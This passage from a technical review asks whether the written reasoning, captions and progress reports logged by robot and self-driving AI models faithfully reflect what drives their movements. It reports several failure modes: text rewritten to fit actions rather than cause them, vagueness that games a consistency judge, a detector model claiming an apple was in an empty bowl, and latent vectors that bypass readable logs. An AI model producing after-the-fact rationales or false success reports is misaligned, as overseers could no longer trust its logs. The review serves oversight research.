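The decision fitted the justification at least 95% of the time in every version. A person who read only the English would therefore have found it coherent, even in the version where the path contradicted the justification more than half the time. If robots are similar, checking a log for internal contradictions would miss most of the mismatches, because they are between the text and the movement.

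Rewarding accurate paths alone raised full consistency from 27.7% to 43.4%, although the reward didn't depend on the text. This is probably because the text usually describes sensible driving, so a model that drives more sensibly matches it more often. The critic's advantage over the judge is only 3.9 percentage points and comes entirely from the two links that involve the path. The judge did better on the links that involve the scene.

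The critic's version had an average path error 3.7% higher than that of the version trained only for accuracy. Foutter and colleagues put the increase at about 5%, and on American roads it was 3.0%. The increase seems modest, but on German roads 38.6% of the outputs from the critic's version still contained at least one inconsistency.

### Hazards that weren't there before

Ordinary driving scenes rarely reveal whether a model's reasoning affects its driving. Foutter and colleagues therefore used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist, to 66 German scenes. They ran each model on the original and altered images, then used Gemini to judge whether the text identified the hazard and gave a suitable response, whether the path was adjusted for the hazard, and whether the text and path were consistent.

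| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Both, consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's reward | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Judge's reward | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Path reward | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues describe the critic's result as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo. The difference is five successful scenes against Alpamayo's three, which could easily be chance. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, so the low scores partly reflect unfamiliar pictures.

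The first two columns are more informative for anyone reading a log. The critic-trained model's path responded suitably in 21 scenes, but its text gave both the hazard and a suitable response in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the path changed in the right direction without the text giving both. Some of those changes may have been chance variation between runs. In the others, the image seems to have changed the path through the bypass, and the text left out the reason.

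The opposite failure also occurred when the team added a cyclist to one scene. The model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down, but its planned speed went up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing. The critic-trained model mentioned the cyclist and braked.

Manalu and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, erasing the object cited in a model's reasoning as the cause of its manoeuvre. The new reasoning never mentioned the erased object, which is good evidence that the text responds to the scene. But the planned path didn't always change with the text. In one case, Alpamayo's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

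### Checking before the robot moves

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and rejects movements that don't fit the text. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for a simulated robot arm in *Do What You Say*. They define the gap between text and movement as a mismatch between the model's written plan and the physical outcome of its movements, as when the plan is to pick up the soup but the arm picks up the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, their model's written plans were always correct and most failures came from the movement, so it made sense to trust the text and filter the movements.

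The check runs each time the model writes a new step:

1. The model generates ten possible sequences of movements for the step. They differ because the model chooses partly at random.
2. Each sequence plays out in its own copy of the simulator until the model is ready to write again.
3. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, receives the written step, a picture from the start of the task and the predicted final picture. It answers whether the step has been completed.
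4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

On familiar tasks, the success rate reached 94% to 97%, depending on the training data. The check helped more when the robot had to combine familiar skills in new ways. In those tasks, increasing the number of candidates from one to ten improved success by 15%. With the camera and background changed, the robot succeeded only 45% of the time, still over 17 points better than the next best method.

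These results are probably close to a best case. The robot acted in the same kind of simulator that predicted the outcomes, so the predictions were very accurate. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and either could be wrong. The check also can't help if all ten candidates are bad, and GPT-4o sometimes misjudged fine contact between the gripper and an object.

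Wu and colleagues say they improve faithfulness, but they measure consistency. Their filter does, however, give the text a causal role that it might not have had before. If someone changed the written step from the soup to the butter, GPT-4o should reject the sequences that end with the soup. The text has this effect only when the candidates differ. If all ten would have picked up the soup, the filter could not have changed which object the robot picked up. A reader could tell which case it was only if the log included the rejected candidates.

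For driving, Yu and colleagues tested automatic checkers on their 100 usable texts. Given only the car's path, a checker built on Claude Opus 5.5 caught 18 of the 26 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms. Given the lane's position as well, it caught 21 and raised four false alarms. Most of the errors that disappeared were like the bin on the bend.

Checking plans fast enough is harder. Alpamayo makes a new plan ten times a second, and a checker based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds, so it could check only about one plan in 38. A specialised model called Jev 1.14 took about a tenth of a second but raised 22 false alarms. An investigator reviewing a log afterwards could use the slow, accurate checker. But of the nine unsafe paths in the sample, seven contradicted their text and two agreed with it, so even a perfect checker of this kind would miss some dangerous plans.

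### Teaching a planner to follow any decision

Zhang and colleagues changed the training data so that a path couldn't be right unless it followed the decision. In an ordinary recording, each scene has one decision and one path, so a model can learn to produce both from the image. The inequality in *APT* describes this shortcut. The team kept the expert's route and changed only the speed, which produced extra paths for stopping, slowing down, keeping speed or speeding up in the same scene. They discarded any that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. Most scenes then had at least two correct paths, and only the decision determined which one the model should produce.

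The driving model Commit2Drive contradicted its stated speed decision on 1.8% of frames in a test on ten routes. In a similar comparison, removing the extra paths raised the rate from 2.0% to 25.0%. The model's consistency doesn't seem to have made its driving worse. It completed 55.9% of the full set of 220 routes, while MindDrive completed 46.6% on the same hardware and 55.1% in its developers' own tests.

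The team also forced the decision to a different value and checked whether the path changed to match, which tests whether the decision controls the path and not just how often the two agree. Commit2Drive's path followed the new decision on at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. Commit2Drive's stated decision therefore determined its plan when the choice was between four speeds.

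This system comes closer than most driving models to passing a message between modules, because one part makes the decision and another plans the path, although both use the same underlying language model. The planning part receives a code for one of the four decisions and a number such as the target speed, rather than an English sentence. The sentence expresses the same decision for people. The message the planner receives is therefore more like the command words in OpenMind's robot dog than Gemini's free-form instructions.

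Nearly all of Commit2Drive's plans matched its stated decisions when the model made them, but the car's actual movement differed from the stated decision on 52.4% of frames. The car makes a new plan before it has finished the last one, so three seconds of driving may combine parts of many plans. Someone checking a log would normally compare the text with the actual movement, and so would find a mismatch about half the time. A model whose text matches its plans less often can still match its movement more often. For another model, SimLingo, Zhang and colleagues found a mismatch of 49.3% with the plan but only 21.0% with the movement.

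### Truer stories, or better-matched ones?

A model can earn a reward for consistency by changing its movement to follow the text, or by changing the text to fit the movement it was going to make anyway. Either would reduce the number of contradictions, but the second would make the text more convincing without making it any truer. Something like this happened when Somov and colleagues trained a language model on factual claims. Its answers agreed with its written checks far more often after training, but it followed edits to those checks no more than before.

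Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency "does not certify the underlying computation". They didn't edit the trained model's text to find out which of the two had happened.

The second is a worry because Gemini wrote the justifications in the training data after seeing the path the human had driven, and was told not to mention that path. Each justification is therefore a guess about why the person drove that way. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes a similar procedure, which starts from the recorded movement and selects the reason in the scene that fits it best. It acknowledges that the same movement can have different causes. If a driver slowed for a child on the pavement just before a speed bump, the training text might give the bump as the reason. A model trained on thousands of such examples learns to write reasons that fit its movements, regardless of what produces them.

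The instructions given to Gemini for judging consistency also have a loophole. A justification that makes no specific claim about movement counts as consistent with any path, so a model could improve its score by becoming vaguer. Foutter and colleagues don't report whether theirs did. Gemini also labelled the critic's training data and scored the final results, so a mistake it makes regularly could go undetected throughout. The human check covered records from the critic's dataset, not the outputs of the finished driving model.

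Two of the team's other rewards were meant more directly to make the text influence the path. One rewarded the model for text that increased its confidence in the path it then produced. Full consistency on German roads was 25.0%, lower than with imitation alone. The other rewarded the model for being more confident in its path with its own text than with text for a different manoeuvre. Consistency was 43.9%, about the same as when the team rewarded accurate paths alone. The team again measured only consistency, so it isn't clear whether either reward increased the text's influence on the path.

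The forced decisions in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are the best answer to the objection so far, because they show that training can make a plan follow its text rather than merely resemble it. But they answer it only for decisions, not for the reasons behind them. "Slow down to 4 metres per second" may completely determine the path without explaining why the car slowed, and if the text does include a reason, comparing the text with the movement can't test it.

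Making a robot follow its text is also desirable only if the text is right. Wu and colleagues could rely on their model's plans because they were almost always correct on familiar tasks. But a third of the Alpamayo texts that Yu and colleagues examined were unreliable. One described nudging left to overtake while a car was coming the other way. If the path had ignored that text, a checker would have reported a contradiction, even though ignoring it would have been safer for the passengers.

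## What do scene descriptions and progress reports leave out, get wrong or deliver too late?

A planner can use every message it receives and still give the robot the wrong instruction if one of those messages is false. Suppose a captioning model writes "the pan on the stove is empty", the planner sends "put the pan in the sink", and the controller tips out a litre of hot soup. The message log contains exactly what the planner received and sent. Each message fits the one before it, and the movement fits the instruction, so comparing them would not reveal the error. The false caption that caused the spill is in the log, but a reader would need a picture of the pan to know it was false.

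### What a caption leaves out

A caption of a sentence or two leaves out most of the data in an image, including things that matter. A small colour image, 128 pixels on each side, takes up about 393,000 bits uncompressed. The message bus in OpenMind's robot dog, at about 40 bits per second, would have needed more than two and a half hours to carry one. Comparing raw sizes exaggerates the loss, because neighbouring pixels are mostly alike and a planner doesn't need most of them.

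In a hypothetical kitchen, a man stands next to a table with a bowl of fruit on it. A bread knife sticks out over the table's edge, and there is a puddle on the floor between the robot and the table. The caption is "You see a man standing next to a table with fruit on it". The man asks for an apple, the planner sends "walk to the table", and the robot slips. The log would contain a true description and a sensible instruction, but no mention of the puddle.

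The reader also couldn't tell whether the VLM had missed the puddle or had detected it and left it out. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) separated these faults by asking models follow-up questions about the same image, such as whether a person next to a wall was holding something. If the model could then name the object, the researchers concluded that it had recognised the object but omitted it. An investigator could try this with the robot's VLM if the developer had stored the image, although a pointed question may also help a model find something it missed the first time.

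Some omissions come from the prompt. Murlidaran and Eckstein told the models to leave out objects that don't help explain the scene. Hu and colleagues, in their study of layered robots at Google DeepMind, told the describing model to be concise and "focus only on task relevant objects". Instructions like these keep descriptions short, but they can also lead the model to omit a hazard that seems unrelated to the task, such as a puddle in the path of a robot fetching an apple.

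### Errors in descriptions of robot scenes

VLMs have become very good at describing everyday scenes. Murlidaran and Eckstein compared one-sentence descriptions from models released between 2017 and 2025 with those of 20 people, using 100 ordinary photographs and 100 film frames of complicated social situations. The recent models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, were about as accurate as the best human descriptions. They rarely missed an important object, misidentified one or invented one.

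A robot also needs to know where things are relative to each other, and models do much worse at this. *EmbodimentSemantic* (Jaber, S N and colleagues, 2026) gave ten VLMs images from simulated LIBERO tasks, along with lists of seven objects and eight relations, such as "is left of" and "is inside". The models had to list which relations held between which objects. The F1 score combines the share of the relations a model listed that were true with the share of the true relations that it listed, and a perfect list scores 1.

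The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.567 with a fixed camera and 0.377 with a camera on the robot's wrist. With the fixed camera, it listed 96.8% of the kinds of relation it should have, but often attached them to the wrong objects. Across all the models, the average scores were 0.278 for "is left of", 0.196 for "is on top of" and 0.153 for "contains". A planner needs the last two relations to know whether the robot has put something away.

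These scores can't be read directly as a rate of false sentences. The images were tiny, and left and right followed the simulator's coordinates, not the picture. Each pair of objects also had only one accepted relation in each direction. If a bowl was 20 centimetres to the left of a plate and 25 centimetres in front of it, only "in front of" counted as correct, even though "left of" was also true. The software that produced the reference answers inferred "on top of" from relative height and overlapping outlines in the image, so some of those answers may be wrong. Still, the contrast with everyday captions suggests that a robot's log is more likely to be wrong about where an object is than about whether it is there.

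### What better descriptions did for a planner

Hu and colleagues measured how much the description affects a layered robot's success. Their simulated robot had two arms and worked at a table. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the planner, and it sent a new instruction to the controller every eight seconds. The planner always received the camera image, and the team varied the text that came with it:

- no description;
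- a plain description, written by a VLM from the image;
- a description that also drew on boxes which a VLM had placed around the objects;
- a description that also drew on the simulator's exact data about which objects were touching.

The tests covered five short tasks, five long tasks and five with indirect instructions, such as "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl". Each figure below is the success rate over 1,000 attempts.

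| What the planner received | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 67.6% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Image and plain description | 67.9% | 35.7% | 62.8% |
| Image and description with object boxes | 73.9% | 47.9% | 68.5% |
| Image and description with contact data | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |

The plain description didn't help on any group of tasks, and it lowered success on indirect instructions by 6.4 points, more than chance would plausibly explain. This is possibly because the describing model had to judge which objects were relevant before the system had worked out what the instruction meant. If it took the orange for the sourest fruit, it might have left out the lime.

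Contact data helped most, adding 13.5 points on long tasks compared with the image alone. It can be hard to tell from a picture whether a gripper is touching a banana or hovering just above it, and the next instruction depends on which is true. The simulator supplied this information. A real robot would need touch sensors or a better VLM, and Hu and colleagues recommend work on both.

### Did the planner use the text or the image?

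Hu and colleagues were surprised that object boxes helped, because the image should already contain all the information in them. They suggest that VLMs tend to ignore images as tasks get harder, citing earlier tests. If so, the description could determine a planner's choice even when the planner also receives the image. A log of descriptions would then be better evidence of why the planner acted than the system's design suggests.

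The paper's results only partly fit the idea that the planner ignored the image. If it had, any reasonable description should have helped, but the plain one didn't. The gain from contact data has another possible explanation, since the simulator supplied facts that the image may not have shown. The object boxes are the best evidence that the planner ignored the image, because a VLM derived them from that same image. But placing the boxes is an extra step, and it may have produced positions that the planner couldn't work out while also choosing an instruction.

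Other studies differ on how much VLMs rely on images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested six freely downloadable models with and without images. Without them, accuracy on its basic questions fell from 40–69% to 5–9%, so the models had been relying heavily on the images. *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025) asked where things were, which is closer to a robot planner's work. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 58.8% with images and 53.8% without. Those models are old, and the small gain could mean either that they made little use of the images or that they used them but couldn't work out the answer.

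Both of these comparisons removed the image, whereas Hu and colleagues' planner received an image and a description together. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) paired images with false captions and asked models to report what was in either the image or the caption. Almost every model became less accurate when the two conflicted. A false description could therefore mislead a planner that has a good image, and the image can also interfere with how a model uses the text.

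Hu and colleagues compared only average success rates. They could have tested their suggestion by keeping the image fixed, changing "the banana is on the table" to "the banana is in the bowl", and counting how often the planner's next instruction changed.

### False reports of success

A planner also needs feedback on whether its last instruction worked. The robot's software can report this, but it may do so without checking the result. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined 1,000 simulated attempts, all flagged as successes. Of the 500 attempts to transfer an object, 238 had failed, as had 159 of the 500 attempts to insert one. The objects varied in position and slipperiness, so an ordinary robot's failure rates could be quite different.

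Many developers instead show a VLM the recording and ask whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, most of them with real robots. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures that a model judges correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four.

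The models judged success fairly reliably when an object had clearly moved to the right or wrong place, but did little better than guessing when success depended on contact. On assembly tasks, such as pushing a part fully into its socket, no model's accuracy was above 0.60.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, the best freely downloadable model. It tended to treat an unclear result as a success. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl stayed empty, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside it. In another, the gripper never closed. The model wrote that some grapes were between its jaws, as they appeared to be from one camera, but two other views showed them still on the table. The team read only a small share of the errors, so these examples don't show how common each mistake is.

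Gemma's reasoning was longer when its verdict was wrong, averaging 1,868 characters compared with 1,464 when it was right, perhaps because it wrote more about difficult cases. Several careful sentences in a log about how the model checked the bowl would therefore be no reason to trust the result more.

The share of reports that are false also depends on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose a detector judges 77% of successes and 77% of failures correctly, and the robot succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts. The detector reports success for about 54 of the 70 successes (0.77 × 70) and about 7 of the 30 failures (0.23 × 30), so about 11% of its success reports are false. It reports failure for about 23 of the failures and 16 of the successes, so about 41% of its failure reports are false. If the robot succeeds only half the time, both shares are 23%. A detector biased towards reporting success would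 produce more false success reports than this.

Detectors are improving, at least on familiar robots. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a VLM on about 52,600 records of robot attempts, and it reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new attempts by the same type of robot. For robots and laboratories the model hadn't seen, Chen reports a different measure, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. That chance was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 of the model he started from. Navasardyan and colleagues also tested five specialised detectors, and all of them did worse on average than the general models they were built from, though for two the difference was tiny.

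Cropping the recording to the part that shows the outcome raised Gemini's score by 2.3 points. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, so a developer couldn't assume that cropping would improve the verdict on any particular attempt.

### What a planner does after a false "yes"

Hu and colleagues tested what such errors do to a layered robot. They first built the most accurate success detector they could, by giving a VLM the simulator's contact data and explicit rules. For example, an object counted as picked up only if it was touching the gripper and not the table. They then asked the planner for a new instruction when the detector answered "yes", instead of every eight seconds. This raised success from 72.6% to 80.9% on indirect instructions and from 52.4% to 57.4% on long tasks, but made little difference on short tasks.

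The team then corrupted the detector's answers at random, at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, introducing false reports of success in some runs and false reports of failure in others. At 10%, neither kind of error did any harm. At the higher rates, false successes did far more damage than false failures, probably because the planner moved on to a new instruction before the robot had finished the old one. The best model in *FailBench* has an error rate closer to 30% than to 10%, though it judged finished attempts by many different robots.

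False failures may be more harmful on a real robot than in this experiment, where the errors were independent. Even at a 50% error rate, the chance of missing a completed step five times in a row was only about 3% (0.5⁵). A real detector whose camera can't see into the bowl could make the same mistake at every check, and the robot might keep trying to put away a banana that was already there.

A false report can also remain in the planner's history. Hu and colleagues print a prompt for summarising earlier steps that lists each instruction, a "yes" or "no" for whether the robot completed it, and a description of the result. Suppose the entry for "put the banana in the bowl" has a false "yes", and the planner moves on to "put the mug on the plate". The false "yes" is probably why the planner gave the new instruction, and the log correctly records that reason. If the same entry describes the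 banana as being on the table, a careful reader could spot the mistake. But if the same VLM wrote the "yes" and the description from the same unclear image, both could be wrong.

### Messages that arrive after the movement

Even a true message that gives a good reason for a movement can mislead a reader if it arrived too late to cause that movement. The hypothetical timeline below uses the response times that OpenMind's *Core Architecture and Runtime Flow* lists for the planner's fast model, core model and coach. The fast model and the core model receive the same paragraph at the same time.

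| Time | Message | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Fuser: "A child has stepped in front of you" | Is walking forward |
| 0.3 seconds | Fast model: "Stop" | Begins to stop |
| 2 seconds | Core model: "Stop, because a child is in the way" | Has already stopped |
| Up to 30 seconds | Coach: "Keep further away from children" | May be doing something else |

The fast model's single word made the robot start to stop 1.7 seconds before the core model's message. Only the core model's message gives a reason for stopping, so a reader would naturally take it as the explanation, but the core model may have reached the same decision separately and for a different reason. The coach's criticism of the stop came too late to explain it, but could explain a later decision by the core model.

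Some movements begin before any language model has responded. According to OpenMind's *Project Structure*, a robot has dozens of control loops besides the one that handles the messages, and those that keep it stable and moving run 50 to 500 times a second, which is 15 to 150 times before the fast model replies. If the robot slipped on the kitchen puddle and caught itself, no English message would have caused its legs to move, even if a later one mentioned stepping carefully.

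The fuser's paragraph can also combine observations from different moments. OpenMind's loop collects the most recent data from each source, and a caption takes longer to produce than a distance reading. The paragraph might therefore contain "You see a person in front of you" together with a newer reading that the way is clear. A reader could take this for an error, even though each statement was true when its data was captured and the person had walked away in between.

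*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a robot may act on a command computed from an image taken seconds earlier, and the scene may have changed since then. It recommends that researchers report the age of the observation behind each action, measured from when the camera captures it until the action takes effect. A message's timestamp isn't enough to calculate this age, because the image is captured before the message is sent and the robot moves afterward. The survey adds that a simulator hides the problem if it pauses while the model runs. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only static scenes and assumed that delay didn't matter.

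The delay can be much longer than OpenMind's two seconds when the model runs on the robot's own computer. In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026), a small language model, Qwen3-4B, controlled a simulated robot among simulated pedestrians and interpreted delivery requests and signs closing corridors. The model ran on the kind of computer robots carry, and its reasoning took 26 to 93 seconds, depending on the task and on what else the computer was doing.

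Immediate answers avoid the wait, but they sent the robot into a closed corridor in 25% of missions with signs, compared with 1% for full reasoning. Iqbal's robot therefore keeps following its old plan while the model reasons, until a deadline based on where the pedestrians are likely to go. If no new plan has passed a safety check by then, the robot brakes.

That deadline is never more than ten seconds away, so with thinking times like these the robot would usually stop long before the answer arrived. A message log would contain the sign, a long gap and then a decision about the route. A reader could use the decision to explain where the robot went next, but not why it had braked in the middle of a corridor, because a clock and a prediction about pedestrians triggered the braking, and neither produced any English.

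Other systems keep working during the wait. The robot in *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses the skills it already has available while its planner revises the plan. When the revision arrives, the software reconciles it with what the robot has done in the meantime. If the revision begins with "pick up the cup" and the robot picked up the cup three seconds ago, the movement would appear in the log before the matching instruction. A reader who had the messages but not the times of the movements would probably assume the instruction came first.

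## Do receiving modules act on what a message says, and what travels outside the English?

A message can be true and arrive on time without affecting the module that receives it. Some controllers complete familiar tasks even when the instruction is blank, but there is much less evidence from robots about modules that read text and write more text, such as a planner that reads a scene description. The best evidence about these modules comes from experiments on language-model agents that exchange messages while they work on a problem. The agents have no cameras or motors, and researchers mostly give them exam questions and puzzles. The experiments are still relevant because a robot's planner is usually a language model too, and because researchers edit the messages between separate models.

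### Which part of a message changes a decision?

In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), Batra, Thukral and colleagues gave three copies of a language model the same question. Each copy answered alone, then read the other two responses and answered again. The team repeated this with three fairly small models.

To find out which part of a response had the influence, they took cases where two copies disagreed. The receiving copy had answered X, and another copy had answered Y. They showed the receiver the whole response, only its final answer, only its reasoning, or nothing, and measured how strongly the receiver now leaned towards Y:

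*m* = log P(Y) − log P(X)

With the model Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone raised *m* by 0.59, which multiplied the odds of Y over X by about 1.8. The reasoning alone raised *m* by 1.31, which multiplied those odds by about 3.7. The reasoning therefore had 69% of the combined influence (1.31 out of 1.90). With Gemma-4-E4B, the reasoning's share was 60%.

These shares may be a little too high, because the team removed only the line with the final answer, and an argument for Y usually makes the answer obvious. Still, if planners behave similarly, much of the effect of a message like "turn left, because the corridor ahead is closed" may come from the part about the corridor. That part could change the receiver's decision even if it wasn't the sender's real reason for writing "turn left".

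The author label on a message also matters. Each receiver's prompt contained its own previous response and the other copies' responses, labelled by author. The team swapped two of these texts without changing their wording, so that another copy's response appeared as the receiver's own. This raised *m* by 0.75 to 1.30, depending on the model, which multiplies the odds by roughly two to four. Moving a text elsewhere in the prompt while keeping its label changed *m* by at most about 0.03.

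All three models also gave more weight to a sender described as having a strong track record than to one with a poor record. Track record mattered more than whether the sender was described as a professor or a member of the public.

A robot's message log might contain "the drawer is empty" and the name of the module that sent it. The planner's prompt could present that sentence as a camera report, a user's remark or the planner's own earlier note, and the log wouldn't show which unless the developer had stored the whole prompt. If the result carries over to robots, a planner may also be slower to abandon a false statement from its own history than the same statement from another module.

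Batra and colleagues also forced receivers to answer after reading the other responses but before writing any reasoning. They looked only at cases where the receiver later changed its answer. With Qwen, the forced answer already matched the eventual one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when the copies reconsidered without seeing one another's responses. The other two models showed the same pattern, though it was weaker in Llama. A planner that receives "the pan is empty" and writes three sentences about why the pan belongs in the sink may have chosen the sink before writing any of them.

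Agreement between modules can be misleading for a related reason. The team estimated how many independent voters the three copies were worth:

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ measures how far the copies tend to be right or wrong together. The copies are worth three voters if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and one if they always succeed or fail together (ρ = 1). On questions where the copies had first disagreed, twelve rounds of discussion left them worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered separately. If three modules in a log all identify an object as a cup after reading one another's messages, their agreement may be little better than one module's opinion.

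### Lost, unsent or misused

A receiver can also decide badly because the message didn't give it what it needed. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separated three ways this happens, using artificial tasks for which they knew the right answer and exactly what each agent knew.

Sometimes the wording of a message loses information the receiver needs. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If each reports only the probability that they match, both will correctly report 50%, and the receiver still can't tell whether the connectors match. In a harder version that also involved capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the product details gave it in all 60.

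Chu and Shen define the loss as the information about the answer *Y* that is in the agents' evidence *U* but not in their reports *P*, given whatever *S* they all know:

Δ = *I*(*Y*; *U* | *S*, *P*)

In the connector example, the loss is one bit, the entire answer. The loss can also be zero, as when three sensors gave independent readings of a machine's state and the probabilities were enough to reconstruct the exact result. But if one of a robot's modules stores the colour of cup the user wants, another stores the colour of the cup in the gripper, and each sends only "there is a 50% chance that this is the right cup", neither the planner nor a person reading the log can recover the colours.

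In other cases the sender has the evidence but doesn't send it. In one test, one agent had a manual of yes-or-no repair decisions, and another had the error code to look up. Messages were limited to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the agent with the manual had to write without the code, the final answer was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the other agent sent the code first, it was right in all 100. A captioning model that describes a kitchen before anyone has asked for anything has much the same problem as the agent with the manual, because it has no information about whether the planner will need details of the fruit or the puddle.

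Asking first helps only if the agent does ask. Gemma left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 answers right, compared with 37 when the manual's holder simply sent what would fit.

A receiver can get a complete message and still answer incorrectly. For a manual of 1,024 entries, the researchers packed every decision into a compact code, and the whole table reached the final reader. Qwen3.5-27B still answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It got all 25 right when allowed to write up to eight times as much reasoning, so the difficulty was in using the table. Three errors are too few to estimate a rate, but they show how someone reading a log could find the correct fact in a message and wrongly assume that the receiver had used it.

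The compact code also solved the problem of the unsent evidence. For manuals of up to 64 entries, the whole table fitted into one short message, so no request was needed. However, people would struggle to read that message. Many robot designers have made a similar trade-off and gone further by dropping words altogether.

### Vectors between the planner and the controller

A *latent channel* is a connection that carries vectors, or lists of numbers from inside a model, instead of words. Figure's *Helix*, a system for controlling humanoid robots, has one between its planner and its controller. The planner, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers, and a command in English. It runs seven to nine times a second and condenses whatever is relevant to the task into a single vector. The controller, which is almost ninety times smaller,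 uses the latest vector to produce 200 movement commands a second, or roughly 25 for each update from the planner. It also receives the same kinds of images and position data as the planner, so this information can still bypass the planner.

In an example from Figure, a user asked the robot to "pick up the desert item", and the robot chose the nearest hand and picked up a toy cactus. A log of the English would contain the request but nothing about how the robot got from "desert" to the cactus or why it used that hand.

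A later version still works this way. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the planner can specify behaviours such as "carry the bowls to the counter", but it sends the controller a sequence of vectors. In one demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, with 61 actions and no human help. At 200 commands a second, the controller would have produced about 48,000 in that time. The controller also had data from cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips, and a third network below it adjusted the robot's balance 1,000 times a second. *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that Figure's account of the original Helix doesn't explain in detail how the planner reasons while the robot is running.

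*Fast-in-Slow* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) connects the planner and controller even more closely by building both from one language model and using its last few layers as the controller. The planner sends the controller vectors from partway through the model, before the layers that would normally turn them into words, so there is no sentence for a developer to store. The controller runs four times for each update from the planner and also receives fresh images, the robot's position and 3D measurements of the scene.

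One reason for these designs is speed, since a large model takes too long to write a sentence before every movement. Another is that the modules can be trained together. In Helix, errors in the controller's movements can adjust the planner through the vector, so the two parts learn together what to send. Designers also argue that words convey physical detail poorly, and *LaST0* (2026) points to physical properties that are hard to put into language. Most people would struggle to describe in a sentence how hard to grip a wet glass.

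How much the English log misses depends on what the vector contains. In *OpenHelix*, Cui, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a planner and controller of this kind and tested them in simulation. They moved a blue block to the left during a task and compared the planner's vector with the vectors for ordinary words. The closest words mostly described the target, action and position named in the instruction. The similarity scores for "left" and "right" barely changed as the block moved. The vector seemed to contain mostly the same information as the instruction, which an English log would have included anyway.

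Their performance tests fit this reading. The robot attempted five tasks in a row, and the controller alone completed 3.27 on average. Adding the planner's vector raised the average to 3.30, and extra training to make the vector more useful raised it to 3.45. The planner helped more when the team reworded the instructions, raising the average from 1.42 to 2.26 with the extra training. *UniFS* (2026) warns that a planner's vectors go out of date if it updates too rarely. But in Cui and colleagues' system, the age of the planner's information hardly mattered between 10 and 60 steps, perhaps because the vector held little about the scene that could go out of date.

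Comparing a vector with words can reveal only content that resembles words, so this vector may also have carried something else. The system is also small and fairly old, and there is no reason to assume Helix's vectors are as uninformative.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Vectors can also replace the reasoning text inside a single VLA. Huang, Man and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-ThinkAct*, trained a model to use six vectors where an earlier model wrote about 250 tokens. The new model ran seven times as fast as a same-size version of the earlier one.

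A separate small language model can translate the six vectors into English. The robot doesn't need the translation to move, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is occasionally "plausible but inaccurate". The controller instead receives other vectors, which the model computes after these six while planning a path, so even a perfect translation could leave out something that affected the movement.

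Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, never turn their model's vectors into words. They argue that a sentence such as "complete the first subtask" covers so many movements that it gives little information about the next one. In one test, a robot was reaching for a pair of green socks when someone threw the socks to the other side of the workspace. The vectors shifted towards the pattern they had shown when the socks started on that side. The instruction stayed "pick up the green socks" throughout, so a log of the English wouldn't have recorded the change of plan. A plot of vectors can't prove that the shift redirected the arm, since the model could also respond to the new image directly.

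A robot model can also learn to write English reasoning in training without using it to compute movements. In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a robot model at Nvidia and tested them on LIBERO-Plus. The first learned no reasoning text and succeeded 67.6% of the time. The second wrote reasoning text and used it to compute each movement, and it succeeded 73.5% of the time. The third, TacitVLA, learned to write the same text, but the part that produces movement couldn't access it. It succeeded 72.9% of the time. Learning to write the text helped, as it had for Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, but using the text for movement added almost nothing. Skipping it cut the wait before each movement from 495 to 147 milliseconds.

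Lu and colleagues suggest that the model could still write its reasoning while the robot moves, for people to read in settings such as driving. This text couldn't cause the movement, because the model would compute the movement without it.

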